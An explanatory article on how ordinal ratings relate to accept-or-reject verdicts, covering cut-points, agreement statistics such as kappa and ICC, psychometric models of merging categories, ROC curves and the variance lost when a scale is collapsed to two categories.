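# Do ordinal rating scales agree with accept-or-reject judgements?

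## What it means for a rating and a verdict to agree

People who judge the quality of a text, an exam answer or a medical slide usually either rate it on a scale, say from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "very good", or simply accept or reject it. Many projects collect one kind of judgement and then need the other. For example, a team with thousands of five-point ratings may have to decide which outputs are good enough to release. Teams usually convert ratings into verdicts with a rule such as "4 or above counts as accept". The rule works only if it gives the same answers that the same raters would have given to a yes-or-no question, which isn't guaranteed.

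An ordinal rating scale is a set of ordered categories with unknown distances between them. The cut-point is the lowest category that counts as "accept". A derived verdict is the accept-or-reject label produced by applying a cut-point to a rating. A direct verdict is the answer to a question that offers only accept and reject.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now give both ratings and verdicts. A model prompted to score or classify outputs, often those of other language models, is called an LLM judge. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) list binary decisions, questionnaire-style scales, percentages and custom number ranges among the formats in use, and note that researchers often choose between them for convenience or to match an existing benchmark. Developers also use judgements to train reward models, which score a language model's responses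 to guide its further training. A badly placed cut-point does more harm in training because it turns acceptable responses into examples of what to avoid.

### Six outputs and three sets of verdicts

A rater might give six outputs, A to F, the ratings 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A week later, the same rater sees them again and can only accept or reject each one. If the rater accepts A, B and C and rejects the rest, a cutoff that accepts ratings of 4 or higher reproduces those verdicts.

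If the rater also accepts D, a cut at 4 gets D wrong, but a cut at 3 gets all six outputs right. The ratings still place every accepted output above every rejected one, and only the point where "acceptable" begins has moved. This change is called a cut-point shift, and anyone with some direct verdicts for comparison can correct it by moving the cut.

Suppose instead that the rater accepts A, B and D but rejects C, even though C has a higher rating than D. This is an order reversal, and no cut-point can reproduce all the verdicts. The best cut is 3, which makes one error by accepting C. A cut at 4 accepts C and also rejects D, a cut at 5 rejects both B and D, and any cut below 3 accepts E as well as C. The rater may have been careless on one of the two occasions, or the yes-or-no question may have drawn attention to something that had counted for little in the rating, such as one false statement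 in an otherwise well-written answer.

There is also a milder case in which no cut fits. If the rater accepts only A and B, every cut makes at least one error, because B and C are both rated 4. The verdicts distinguish B from C, which the scale was too coarse to do, but they don't reverse the order of any ratings.

Agreement therefore involves at least two questions, whether accepted outputs have higher ratings than rejected ones and whether the cut stays at the same rating. We can check the order without choosing a cut by pairing each accepted output with each rejected one and counting how often the accepted output has the higher rating. When the rater accepts A to D, the accepted output is rated higher in all eight pairs. When the rater accepts A, B and D, it is rated higher in seven of the nine pairs, tied in one and lower in one. Testing whether the cut moves means comparing the best-fitting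 cut across raters, occasions or wordings of the question.

Even when the cut fits perfectly, the verdict discards some of the information in the ratings. The six ratings put 14 of the 15 possible pairs of outputs in order. A cut at 4 keeps 9 of those distinctions and loses the other 5, including the one between D, a near miss, and F, the worst output. Whether that loss matters depends on the decision at hand.

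### Why order alone does not justify an average

A cut-point requires only that a scale have an order, but many routine calculations require more. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. The values on an ordinal scale can be relabelled in any way that preserves their order. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) presents Stevens's argument, one should use only statistics that stay the same under any permitted relabelling. On an ordinal scale, the item at the median passes this test because it remains in the middle, but the mean fails.

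If three raters give response X scores of 5, 5 and 1, and response Y scores of 4, 4 and 4, Y has the higher mean, 4 against 3.67. Relabelling the top category from 5 to 7 keeps the categories in the same order but raises X's mean to 5, which puts X ahead of Y. X has the higher median under both sets of labels. Averaging can also change a verdict. With the original labels and an acceptance threshold of 4, a team that averages first rejects X, while a team that applies the threshold to each rating and then takes a majority accepts X by two to one.

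Stevens was willing to allow averages of ordinal data. He granted that they often lead to fruitful results, but said they are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some statisticians reject his whole approach. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that current users of the classification leave the classical criticisms unanswered and ignore decades of work in data analysis. On either view, how unequal the steps are and how much harm that does remain empirical questions.

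Treating ordinal ratings as evenly spaced can do considerable harm to an analysis. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied human ratings of computer-generated text. They see no reason to believe that, on a six-point fluency scale, "very disfluent" is as far from "disfluent" as "slightly disfluent" is from "slightly fluent", as equal spacing would require. They simulated experiments comparing two text-generating systems and analysed the results with two models, one that treats the points as evenly spaced and one that uses only their order. The ordinal model detected a real difference more often in every setting, and with 50 items it did about as well as the evenly spaced model with 100. The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which favours the ordinal analysis, though Howcroft and Rieser fitted that model to real rating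 data. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) gives a more serious example, in which the two kinds of analysis disagreed about which of two films was rated higher. The ordinal analysis fitted the observed ratings much better.

Rescaling makes the same assumption in a less visible way. To compare scores from scales of different lengths, researchers commonly convert everything to a range from 0 to 1. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, a study of language models that score texts, give the standard formula:

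z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Here r is the raw score, and a and b are the lowest and highest points of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the formula gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so each step is a quarter of the range, whatever the categories meant to the rater. The formula also converts both a 3 on this scale and a 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 to 0.5, although a rater might pass one and fail the other. Kim and colleagues found that an LLM judge's average score for the same set of responses, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, was 97.4 on a scale from 0 to 5 and 89.9 on a deliberately odd scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Rescaling therefore did not make the two scales interchangeable.

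### Measures of agreement and what they hide

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match, with no correction for matches that occur by chance. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives the example of a task in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would match on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

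Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae), where Ao is the raw agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two people match on 70 of 100 items, 54 matches would be expected by chance, and kappa is about 0.35. The ordinary version treats a 5 against a 1 as no worse than a 5 against a 4. It also attributes part of any difference in the raters' acceptance rates to chance, so it can understate a cut-point shift.

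Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated for several raters and with missing ratings. The analyst chooses how far apart each pair of categories should count, but different distances can give different alphas for the same data.

The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. Its consistency form ignores a constant gap between raters, while its absolute-agreement form counts it. If one rater gives four outputs 5, 4, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3, 3 and 2, the consistency form is a perfect 1. But if outputs rated 4 or higher are accepted, the first rater's scores accept three outputs and the second's accept one. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the gap hardly matters to someone who wants the top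 and bottom of a ranking, but it does matter to someone who selects everything above a preset score. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a consistency value higher than the absolute-agreement value as a sign of systematic bias between raters. Both forms do arithmetic on the category numbers, so both depend on the categories being equally spaced.

The share of items whose category changes is the simplest measure to explain. Jo and colleagues divide the rescaled range into equal thirds and count the texts that land in a different third when the scale changes. This count doesn't measure how far a score moves. In their example, a toxicity score that moves from 0.30 to 0.36 changes category, while one that moves from 0.70 to 0.95 does not. The count doesn't measure direction either. If 20% of texts change category, all of them may have moved up, which a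 new cut-off could perhaps correct, or half may have moved up and half down.

Measures that compare accept-or-reject labels at a single cut-point cannot distinguish a shift from a reversal. In the six-output example, if the verdicts accept A to D and the cut is at 4, raw agreement is five in six and kappa is 0.67. Both figures are the same if the verdicts accept A, B and D and the cut is at 3. The two cases can be distinguished only by trying other cuts, which raises agreement to six in six for the first set of verdicts but never above five in six for the second. A study that reports one figure at one cut therefore has not shown which problem it found.

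### Merging categories raises raw agreement

Another difficulty in comparing long scales with yes-or-no labels is that raw agreement can never fall when an analyst merges categories. Ratings that matched before still match, and some that differed now fall in the same category. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, analyses 118 tissue slides that two pathologists sorted into five ordered categories, from 1 for negative to 5 for invasive carcinoma. The table gives their agreement on all five categories, calculated from his published proportions, followed by his figures for each of the four ways to cut the scale in two.

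| Categories | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 against 2–5 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 1–2 against 3–5 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 1–3 against 4–5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 1–4 against 5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Collapsing the two pathologists' ratings into two categories raised their raw agreement from 0.63 to at least 0.84, though neither looked at any slide again. So when raters agree more often on a yes-or-no question than on a five-point scale, some of the gain comes from having fewer categories. The fair comparison is between agreement on the yes-or-no question and agreement on the five-point ratings after they are collapsed into two categories.

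Kappa does not rise as reliably. At the cut between 3 and 4, it drops below its five-category value, even though raw agreement is more than twenty points higher. One pathologist placed 24% of the slides in the two most serious categories and the other placed 8.5% there. In every disagreement at that cut, the first pathologist gave the more serious rating. We would expect this pattern if the two ranked the slides similarly but drew the line in different places.

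A convenient choice of categories can also change kappa. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in any agreement table with three or more categories, trivial cases aside, some merger raises kappa and another lowers it. His example is 200 pairs of parents who each chose one of three personality descriptions for their eldest child. The descriptions have no order, so any two can be merged. The merger with the highest raw agreement, 0.82, has the lowest kappa, 0.31, compared with 0.49 for all three descriptions.

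Warrens proves that, on an ordered scale, linearly weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the number of steps it spans, equals a weighted average of the kappas at all the possible cuts. For the two pathologists, the weighted kappa is 0.65, but their kappa is 0.78 at one cut and 0.46 at another. A clinic that uses one cut to decide whom to treat needs to know the kappa for that cut.

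## When a scale can be cut in two without breaking the model

The agreement between Warrens's two pathologists depended on where he cut the scale. Explaining why requires a model of how a rater chooses a category, which counting matches does not provide. Statisticians who work on tests and questionnaires have several such models, which differ in what a cut does to the data. In the simplest, ratings cut in two behave exactly like answers to a yes-or-no question. In the others, this is true only at particular cuts, or not at all.

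### One line of quality with thresholds along it

The cumulative model starts from latent quality, an unobserved position on a continuous line. Each time a rater judges an output, the rater's impression is the output's latent quality plus some random noise. Thresholds divide the line into stretches, one for each category, and the rating reports the stretch in which the impression falls. A five-point scale has four thresholds. Tutz (2019), in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, derives the model from this picture. In its most common form it is

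logit P(Y ≥ r) = θ − δ_r

Here Y is the rating, θ is the latent quality of the output, and δ_r is the threshold that an impression must reach for the rating to be r or more. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half and positive when p is higher. In Tutz's setting, θ belongs to a person taking a test and the thresholds belong to a question, so the output here corresponds to the test-taker and the rater to the question.

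Moving the cut between accept and reject changes which threshold applies but doesn't change θ. Suppose a rater's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and an output has θ = 1. If acceptance means a rating of 4 or better, the impression must reach 0.5, so the logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the probability of acceptance is 0.62. If it means 3 or better, the threshold is −0.5, so the logit is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

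An analyst can cut the scale without changing the formula, because "accept" means Y ≥ r and the model already gives the probability of that. The result is a binary model with a single threshold, logit P(accept) = θ − δ, which psychologists call the Rasch model. It holds at every cut, with the same θ. *Item response models for the longitudinal analysis of health-related quality of life* (2016) credits Peter McCullagh's 1980 work with the discovery that cumulative models still hold when neighbouring categories are merged.

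A second output, with θ = 0, has a logit of −0.5 at the cut of 4 and 0.5 at the cut of 3. Both logits are 1 lower than the first output's. Two teams should therefore estimate the same gap between the outputs even if they cut the scale in different places or use scales of different lengths. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) makes the same point about survey research, where analysts can compare effects across studies with three, five or ten response levels. The comparison is sound only if all the scales divide up the same latent quality and the raters' noise is the same on each.

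Even when the model holds exactly, a single rating and a single verdict can disagree. Suppose an output has θ = 1 and the threshold for acceptance is still 0.5. The rater scores the output on Monday and gives a direct verdict on Tuesday, with fresh noise each day. The chance that both judgements accept it is 0.62 × 0.62, and the chance that both reject it is 0.38 × 0.38, so they agree with probability 0.53, compared with 0.50 for two coin tosses. For an output with θ = 3, which is further from the threshold, the probability is 0.86. Two direct verdicts from the same rater would agree no more often. Researchers therefore need to know how often raters contradict themselves when they repeat a judgement before they can treat mismatches between ratings and verdicts as order reversals.

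### A rating as a row of yes-or-no answers

Any rating on a five-point scale can be written as answers to four yes-or-no questions: whether the output deserves at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4, and a 5. A rating of 4 becomes yes, yes, yes, no. A sequence in which no yes follows a no is called a Guttman pattern, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. Only five of the 16 possible sequences have this pattern. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, points out that ordered ratings always have it, whichever model describes them. A rater using the scale cannot call an output at least a 4 but not at least a 3, so finding the pattern in ratings is no evidence for the cumulative model.

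Raters can contradict themselves when yes-or-no questions are asked separately. For example, a rater might judge a text good enough to publish and, an hour later, not good enough to show a colleague. Tutz shows that yes-or-no answers add up to a cumulative scale if they form Guttman patterns, in which a yes to one question comes with a yes to every easier one. A stricter question then can't have a higher chance of a yes than an easier one. A researcher can check this by asking several direct questions of increasing strictness.

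### A model of choices between neighbours

The adjacent-category model describes the choice between each category and the one just below it:

ln(P(Y = r) / P(Y = r − 1)) = θ − δ_r

The step parameter δ_r is now the quality at which a rater is as likely to choose r as r − 1. Psychometricians call this version the polytomous Rasch model or the partial credit model. With two categories it is the ordinary Rasch model, so it looks like a natural extension of that model to longer scales.

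Take three categories, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with both step parameters at 0. The probabilities of the three categories then stand in the ratio 1 : e^θ : e^(2θ). If only the top category counts as "accept", the log-odds of acceptance are

2θ − ln(1 + e^θ)

In a Rasch model, the log-odds rise by 1 whenever θ rises by 1. Here the slope is close to 2 for very poor outputs, 1.5 at θ = 0 and close to 1 for very good ones. If categories 1 and 2 both count as "accept", the log-odds are θ + ln(1 + e^θ), and the slope rises from about 1 to about 2 as outputs improve.

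| Latent quality θ | Log-odds, accepting only 2 | Rise | Log-odds, accepting 1 or 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4.13 | | −1.87 | |
| −1 | −2.31 | 1.81 | −0.69 | 1.19 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.19 | 4.13 | 1.81 |

The log-odds for an output with θ = 2 are higher than for an output with θ = 1 by 1.19 at the strict cut and by 1.81 at the lenient one. Two teams with the same ratings and different cuts would disagree about how far apart the outputs are but agree about which is better, since the log-odds increase with θ in both columns. Tutz (2019), in *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?*, shows that in every adjacent-category model the chance of a rating at or above any cut increases with θ. Merging categories therefore does not reverse the expected order of outputs, although it distorts the distances between them.

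Tutz also describes a construction by the psychometrician David Andrich that makes the distortion easier to see. A rater decides each step separately, yes or no, and discards any row of answers that breaks the Guttman pattern. The number of yeses in the remaining rows follows the adjacent-category model. With θ and both step parameters at 0, each decision is equally likely to be yes or no, so the four possible rows are equally likely. The rater discards "no, yes", which leaves three equally likely rows, and only one of them reaches the top category, so its chance is one third. If the rater faced the upper step alone, there would be nothing to discard, and the chance of a yes would be one half. The derived and direct verdicts therefore differ even though the output and the step parameter are the same. Tutz concedes that it is hard to find a realistic mental process behind the model.

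### The dispute over merging

Rasch wrote in 1966 that if his model holds with five categories, it is "mathematically almost impossible" for the three-category model to hold as well (quoted in Andrich, 1995, *Further Remarks on Nondichotomization of Graded Responses*). Jansen and Roskam (1986) made this an objection to the model in *Latent Trait Models and Dichotomization of Graded Responses*. They argued that response categories are an arbitrary division of a continuum from total rejection to total acceptance, so the results of measurement should not depend on the division a researcher chooses. They then proved that the polytomous Rasch model does not meet this requirement when an analyst cuts existing ratings in two, unless its parameters satisfy a rather special condition.

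Their proof covers dichotomization "after the fact", when the ratings already exist. They distinguished this from dichotomization "before the fact", when a researcher designs a two-option question. They concluded that the value of the model is questionable if the two do not differ in any essential way.

Three years later, Roskam and Jansen (1989), in *Conditions for Rasch-Dichotomizability of the Unidimensional Polytomous Rasch Model*, found a less restrictive condition for dichotomizing but still held that the logic of the model rules it out in general. In their simulation, the dichotomized data were closely related to the Birnbaum model, a binary model whose slope can differ from 1. The three-category example may explain why. A straight line with a slope of 1.5, drawn through the log-odds at θ = 0, gives acceptance probabilities within five percentage points of the exact ones at every level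 of quality, so in this example a binary model loses little accuracy if its slope can vary.

Andrich (1995), in *Models for measurement, precision, and the nondichotomization of graded responses*, defends the Rasch model by arguing that extra categories make a measurement more precise, so a model that reflects precision should change when an analyst discards some of it by merging categories. The exception is a pair of categories between which raters choose at random. Merging those loses nothing, and the Rasch model permits it. In an exchange of letters, *Rasch sensitivity and Thurstone insensitivity to graded responses* (Andrich and Wright, 1994), they add that if raters can work with only four of seven categories, an analyst can detect this from the fit of a Rasch model and merge categories accordingly. Andrich objects that the cumulative model, which he associates with the psychologist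 Louis Thurstone, cannot reveal this problem because it allows any grouping equally.

Some raters ignore much of the scale. Wright and Linacre (1992), in *Combining and Splitting Categories*, describe three people who rated on a nine-point scale. One used only the five odd-numbered points, another used those five and a single even-numbered one, and the third kept to the centre. Wright and Linacre recommend merging the categories differently for each rater, but add that, in practice, reasonable alternative groupings often fit about equally well and lead to equivalent results. The effect of moving a cut-point also depends on the rater, because "6 or above" and "7 or above" are the same rule for a rater who never gives a 6 but may be quite different rules for someone else.

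Even if Andrich's defence succeeds, it does little to help a team that wants to turn ratings into verdicts. His *Distinctive and incompatible properties of two common classes of IRT Models* (1995) sets out which properties hold under each model when a researcher joins two categories and then collects new data. Under the cumulative model, the probability of the joined category equals the sum of the two original probabilities. Under the Rasch model, the estimated location of the thing measured stays the same, but the probabilities do not add up. A verdict derived from ratings can replace a direct one only if they do. So if raters behave as the Rasch model describes, cutting their ratings in two will give the wrong acceptance rate even when the raters are perfectly consistent.

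### Why conditions matter

Tutz attributes the difference to the binary choices that make up each model. The cumulative model compares all the categories at or above a cut with all those below it, so it always uses every category. The adjacent-category model compares two neighbouring categories, given that the rating falls in one of them. Merging categories changes the options in that condition, so the original formula no longer applies.

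The same problem affects the sequential model, in which a person can attempt each step only after completing the one before. Tutz's example is the problem (√49 − 9)³, where a pupil must find that √49 is 7, then that 7 − 9 is −2, then that the cube of −2 is −8. Quality checks that stop at the first failure work in the same way. Everyone attempts the first step, so a cut there leaves a Rasch model. For a later cut, the probabilities of passing each step up to that point must be multiplied together. If θ = 1 and every step has difficulty 0, the chance of passing the first step is 0.73, and the chance of passing the first two is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. The log-odds of that product do not rise at a constant rate with θ, so a cut at the second step does not leave a Rasch model.

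### Choosing a side and then a strength

People rating on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" may first decide whether they agree and then how strongly. Tree models describe rating as a series of such branching decisions. In Tutz's four-category example, the choice between agreeing and disagreeing follows a binary model with trait θ. The choice between "weakly" and "strongly" follows further binary models, each with its own trait.

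Cutting such a scale in the middle recovers exactly which side the rater chose, and that choice depends only on θ. With a cut anywhere else, the result also depends on the strength of the rating, which can reverse the order of two outputs. Suppose output X has a 0.73 chance of landing on the favourable side and Y has a 0.88 chance. X is vivid, so raters who favour it do so strongly 80% of the time. Y is correct but dull, so raters who favour it do so strongly only 50% of the time. With the cut in the middle, Y is ahead by 0.88 to 0.73. If only the strongest category counts as "accept", X is ahead by 0.58 to 0.44. This reversal doesn't depend on careless rating, and adding more raters would not remove it.

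How serious this is depends on what drives the second decision. Tutz criticises trees with separate traits for making poor use of the ordered categories, since a person's tendency to agree probably also affects the strength of the answer. He describes newer trees that use the same trait at both stages. In one version for a six-point scale, raters first choose between the lower three and upper three categories, and a cumulative model with a rescaled θ then places the answer within that half. An additional parameter represents a preference for moderate answers. It pulls ratings towards 3 on the lower side and 4 on the upper side but doesn't affect the choice of side. Counting ratings of 4 and above as acceptances therefore treats cautious and emphatic raters alike, whereas counting only 5 and 6 makes cautious raters look harsher than they are.

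If raters start by picking a side, the middle cut on an even-numbered scale is special because it captures that first choice. A team that plans to derive verdicts from a six-point scale would benefit from wording the labels so that the boundary between 3 and 4 also separates acceptable from unacceptable. However, an even number of points does not ensure that raters start by picking a side. *A psychometric modeling approach to fuzzy rating data* (2021) gives two trees for six categories, which differ in how they treat the middle two.

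An odd-numbered scale has a middle category, so no cut divides it evenly. *Jointly modeling rating responses and times with fuzzy numbers* (2022) includes a three-category tree in which a rater first decides whether to be neutral and, if not, whether to agree or disagree. Tutz cites work by Kulas and colleagues on whether respondents use the midpoint to express a moderate position or as a "dumping ground" when they are unsure or the question does not apply. He warns that if they use it as a dumping ground, scoring it as one more step along the scale may produce strongly biased results.

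A middle category can also make a cut misleading. Suppose 10% of raters give output P the middle category of a five-point scale, and 60% of the rest favour it. For output Q, 40% are neutral and 80% of the rest are favourable. A cut at 4 counts neutral raters as rejecting, so P has an acceptance rate of 54% and Q has 48%. A cut at 3 counts them as accepting, which gives P 64% and Q 88%. If a yes-or-no question forced the neutral raters to choose, and they split as the others did, the acceptance rates would be 60% and 80%. The cut at 4 therefore gets the order wrong, and the cut at 3 exaggerates the gap. When most raters dislike both outputs, the cut at 3 can instead reverse their order. We can't tell from the ratings how neutral raters would actually split.

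### Criteria and ROC curves

Signal detection theory also leads to the cumulative model. It assumes that an outside standard divides outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, and that each output gives the rater a noisy amount of evidence on a single axis. The rater accepts an output if its evidence exceeds one criterion on that axis, and needs N − 1 criteria to rate outputs on an N-point scale. Models of graded preferences also use criteria on an axis, but the axis measures the difference between two responses.

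The hit rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the rater accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that the rater accepts. A stricter criterion lowers both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. The table is for the rater from the first example, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, when acceptable outputs have θ = 1 and unacceptable ones have θ = −1.

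| Lowest rating that counts as "accept" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

One set of ratings yields four points on the ROC curve, while a set of yes-or-no answers yields only one. To get more points from yes-or-no answers, an experimenter must make the rater stricter or more lenient, for example by changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms. If the evidence is the same in both tasks, the points from both should lie on the same curve.

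A direct verdict with its criterion at 0 would give a hit rate of 0.73 and a false-alarm rate of 0.27. No cut on the five-point scale gives those rates, but they lie on the same curve as the cuts, between the points for 4 and 3, because the rater's criterion falls between two of the scale's boundaries. If the direct verdict instead gave a hit rate of 0.62 with the same false-alarm rate, a shift in criterion could not explain the result, because the cut at 4 achieves that hit rate with fewer false alarms. The yes-or-no question would have either made the rater's judgement noisier or led the rater to rely on poorer evidence.

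The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable output has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting as half. The pair comparison in the six-output example is the same calculation, with the rater's own verdicts determining which outputs are acceptable. When the rater accepts A, B and D, the area is 7.5 / 9, or 0.83.

Scores and verdicts can trace the same curve while disagreeing about many individual outputs, so matching curves are weaker evidence of agreement than they may seem. This could happen if a rater attended mostly to style when scoring and mostly to accuracy when giving verdicts, and both predicted the outside standard equally well. To rule this out, researchers need to collect both kinds of judgement on the same items and compare them item by item.

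### Merging answers and asking a different question

Each model describes ratings from people who saw the whole scale, whereas people giving a direct verdict see only two options. The cumulative model gives the same formula for the cut ratings and the direct verdicts only if the rater's threshold, noise and sense of quality stay the same when the other options are removed, and no proof can establish that they do.

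Roskam's *Graded Responses and Joining Categories* (1995) replied to Andrich's defence of the Rasch model. In the passages Andrich quotes, Roskam held that the rule for joining categories depends on what the categories mean and is independent of any measurement model. He thought the crucial question was what people do when they meet different sets of categories. Andrich thought researchers should instead first work out how people would have to respond for extra categories to add precision, and then design the scale, or teach people to use it, accordingly. But he accepted that only data can show whether people respond that way, which brought the two sides close to agreement on this point.

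Andrich also had a reason, borrowed from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, to expect that raters would not treat the categories as fixed. Saussure argued that words for related ideas limit one another's meanings, so that if a language lost its word for "dread", the neighbouring words would take over its meaning. Category labels may work the same way. "Reject" probably covers more cases when the only alternative is "accept" than when a reviewer can also choose "revise".

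There is some evidence that the number of categories on a scale changes how people use each one. Andrich summarises a 1991 study by Harris in which the same graders marked a set of essays in two formats, one with three categories and one with four. The first three categories had identical definitions in both formats, and the fourth was a subset of the third. The top two categories of the longer scale together held a different number of essays from the top category of the shorter one, so merging them did not reproduce the shorter scale's results. The proportions in the two lowest categories also differed between the formats. In a second study, people divided a line to show how much of it each category covered, and they drew the lowest two categories differently depending on whether there was a fourth at the top.

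Andrich took part in the argument he summarizes, and he gives no figures, so the size of the effect remains unclear. Roskam said he knew of no case in which the rule for joining categories had failed. Andrich attributed this partly to people assuming the rule held and never testing it. Harris's graders also moved only between three categories and four, whereas going from five to two removes the midpoint and every difference of strength at once. That might disturb the boundary of acceptability more than one extra category did, or less if raters already have a firm idea of what they would accept. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people both rate the same items and accept or reject them.

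## How many points a decision needs

Harris's results concern how people use categories, but even a rater with perfectly stable thresholds gives less information by accepting or rejecting an output than by placing it in one of five categories. We can calculate this loss, which is large for two categories and small beyond five, but it is a poor guide to how many points a decision needs.

### The variance that categories keep

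Suppose latent quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a rater sorts outputs into categories without noise. For someone who sees only an output's category, the best estimate of its quality is the average quality of the outputs in that category. The scale keeps the variance of these estimates and discards the variation of outputs around their category's average.

With a single cut at t, the outputs above it have an average quality of φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)), and those below it have an average of −φ(t) / Φ(t). Here φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t and Φ(t) is the share of outputs below t. *PolarQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, gives the general formula for these averages. Squaring each one and weighting it by its share of the outputs gives

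variance kept = φ(t)² / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)))

A cut in the middle, at t = 0, keeps 2/π of the variance, or about 64%.

With more categories, the best position for each boundary depends on the others. *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* (Eubank, 1982) shows that each boundary should lie midway between the averages of the two categories it separates. For five categories and a normal distribution, the boundaries are at ±0.38 and ±1.24 standard deviations from the mean, and the categories hold about 11%, 24%, 30%, 24% and 11% of the outputs. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes, 2018) gives the variance lost with up to 16 categories. The table converts these figures into the percentage of variance kept when the boundaries are optimal.

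| Distribution of quality | 2 categories | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| Exponential (one long tail) | 65% | 82% | 93% | 96% |
| Double exponential (two long tails) | 50% | 74% | 88% | 93% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (very heavy tails) | 41% | 59% | 76% | 84% |

For a normal distribution, adding a third category gains 17 percentage points, while going from five categories to seven gains fewer than four percentage points. Longer scales help more when a few outputs are far better or worse than the rest, as in the last two rows.

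Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, measured the loss in another way. They considered estimates of how much an outcome changes with a predictor. In our case, these might be user satisfaction and quality. Comparing only the average outcomes above and below the predictor's median gives an estimate with 63% of the efficiency of a full regression. This agrees with the first figure in the table, apart from rounding and simulation error.

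ECU's *Dichot Not*, a page of statistical advice, reports the psychologist Gary McClelland's observation that the precision of such an estimate depends on the number of cases multiplied by the variance of the predictor. A proportionally larger sample can therefore make up for lower variance. An analyst with accept-or-reject verdicts needs 1 / 0.637, or 1.57, times as many outputs as one with exact measurements of quality. Matching 100 exact measurements takes 157 verdicts, about 123 three-point ratings or about 109 five-point ratings.

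These figures are minimums. In a comment that Gelman (2015) published in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea*, McClelland objected that Gelman and Park's efficiencies for a three-way split hold only if the predictor and the outcome are uncorrelated, because otherwise grouping the predictor changes the leftover variation in the outcome. The same problem arises with verdicts, because differences in quality among the accepted outputs add scatter to their outcomes. If quality and satisfaction correlate at 0.5, an analyst with only verdicts needs 176 of them rather than 157.

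Badly placed boundaries lose much more of the variance. If quality is normally distributed, a cut that accepts 20% of outputs keeps 49% of the variance, one that accepts 10% keeps 34%, and one that accepts 1% keeps 7%. Cuts that accept 80%, 90% and 99% keep the same percentages, respectively. The best place for a cut depends on the distribution. If quality is exponentially distributed, the best cut accepts the top 20% of outputs and keeps 65% of the variance, while a cut at the median keeps 48%.

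Rater noise reduces the advantage of a long scale. Suppose half the variance in a rater's impressions comes from quality and half from noise. Even a scale with unlimited points would then capture only 50% of the variance in quality. Two categories would capture 32%, five 46% and seven 48%. Two raters who each give an accept-or-reject verdict would together capture 48%, as much as one rater using seven points. Without noise, the second verdict would always match the first and add nothing. These figures depend on raters being as consistent on a long scale as on a short one, which only experiments can establish.

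### A boundary in the right place

A team that only has to accept or reject outputs needs to know which side of a threshold each one falls on, not exactly how good it is. The threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Let p be the chance that an output is good, and suppose that accepting a bad output is a loss of 4 and rejecting a good one is a loss of 1. The expected loss is 4(1 − p) from accepting and p from rejecting, so accepting is better when 4(1 − p) < p, or when p is above 0.8.

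Suppose a rater judges p correctly and reports it on a scale that divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. Five bins have a boundary at exactly 0.8, so the team can accept the top bin and reject the rest. Three bins have boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67. If the outputs are spread evenly over the range, those in the top bin have an average p of 0.83, so the team should accept them all, including those between 0.67 and 0.8 that it would reject if it could tell them apart. Two bins have a boundary at 0.5, and the outputs in the upper bin have an average p of 0.75, which is too low to accept, so the team should reject everything.

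For evenly spread outputs, the expected cost per output of a cut at t works out as

0.4 + 2.5(t − 0.8)²

The 0.4 is unavoidable because even a correctly placed cut accepts some bad outputs and rejects some good ones. The second term is the amount a misplaced cut adds.

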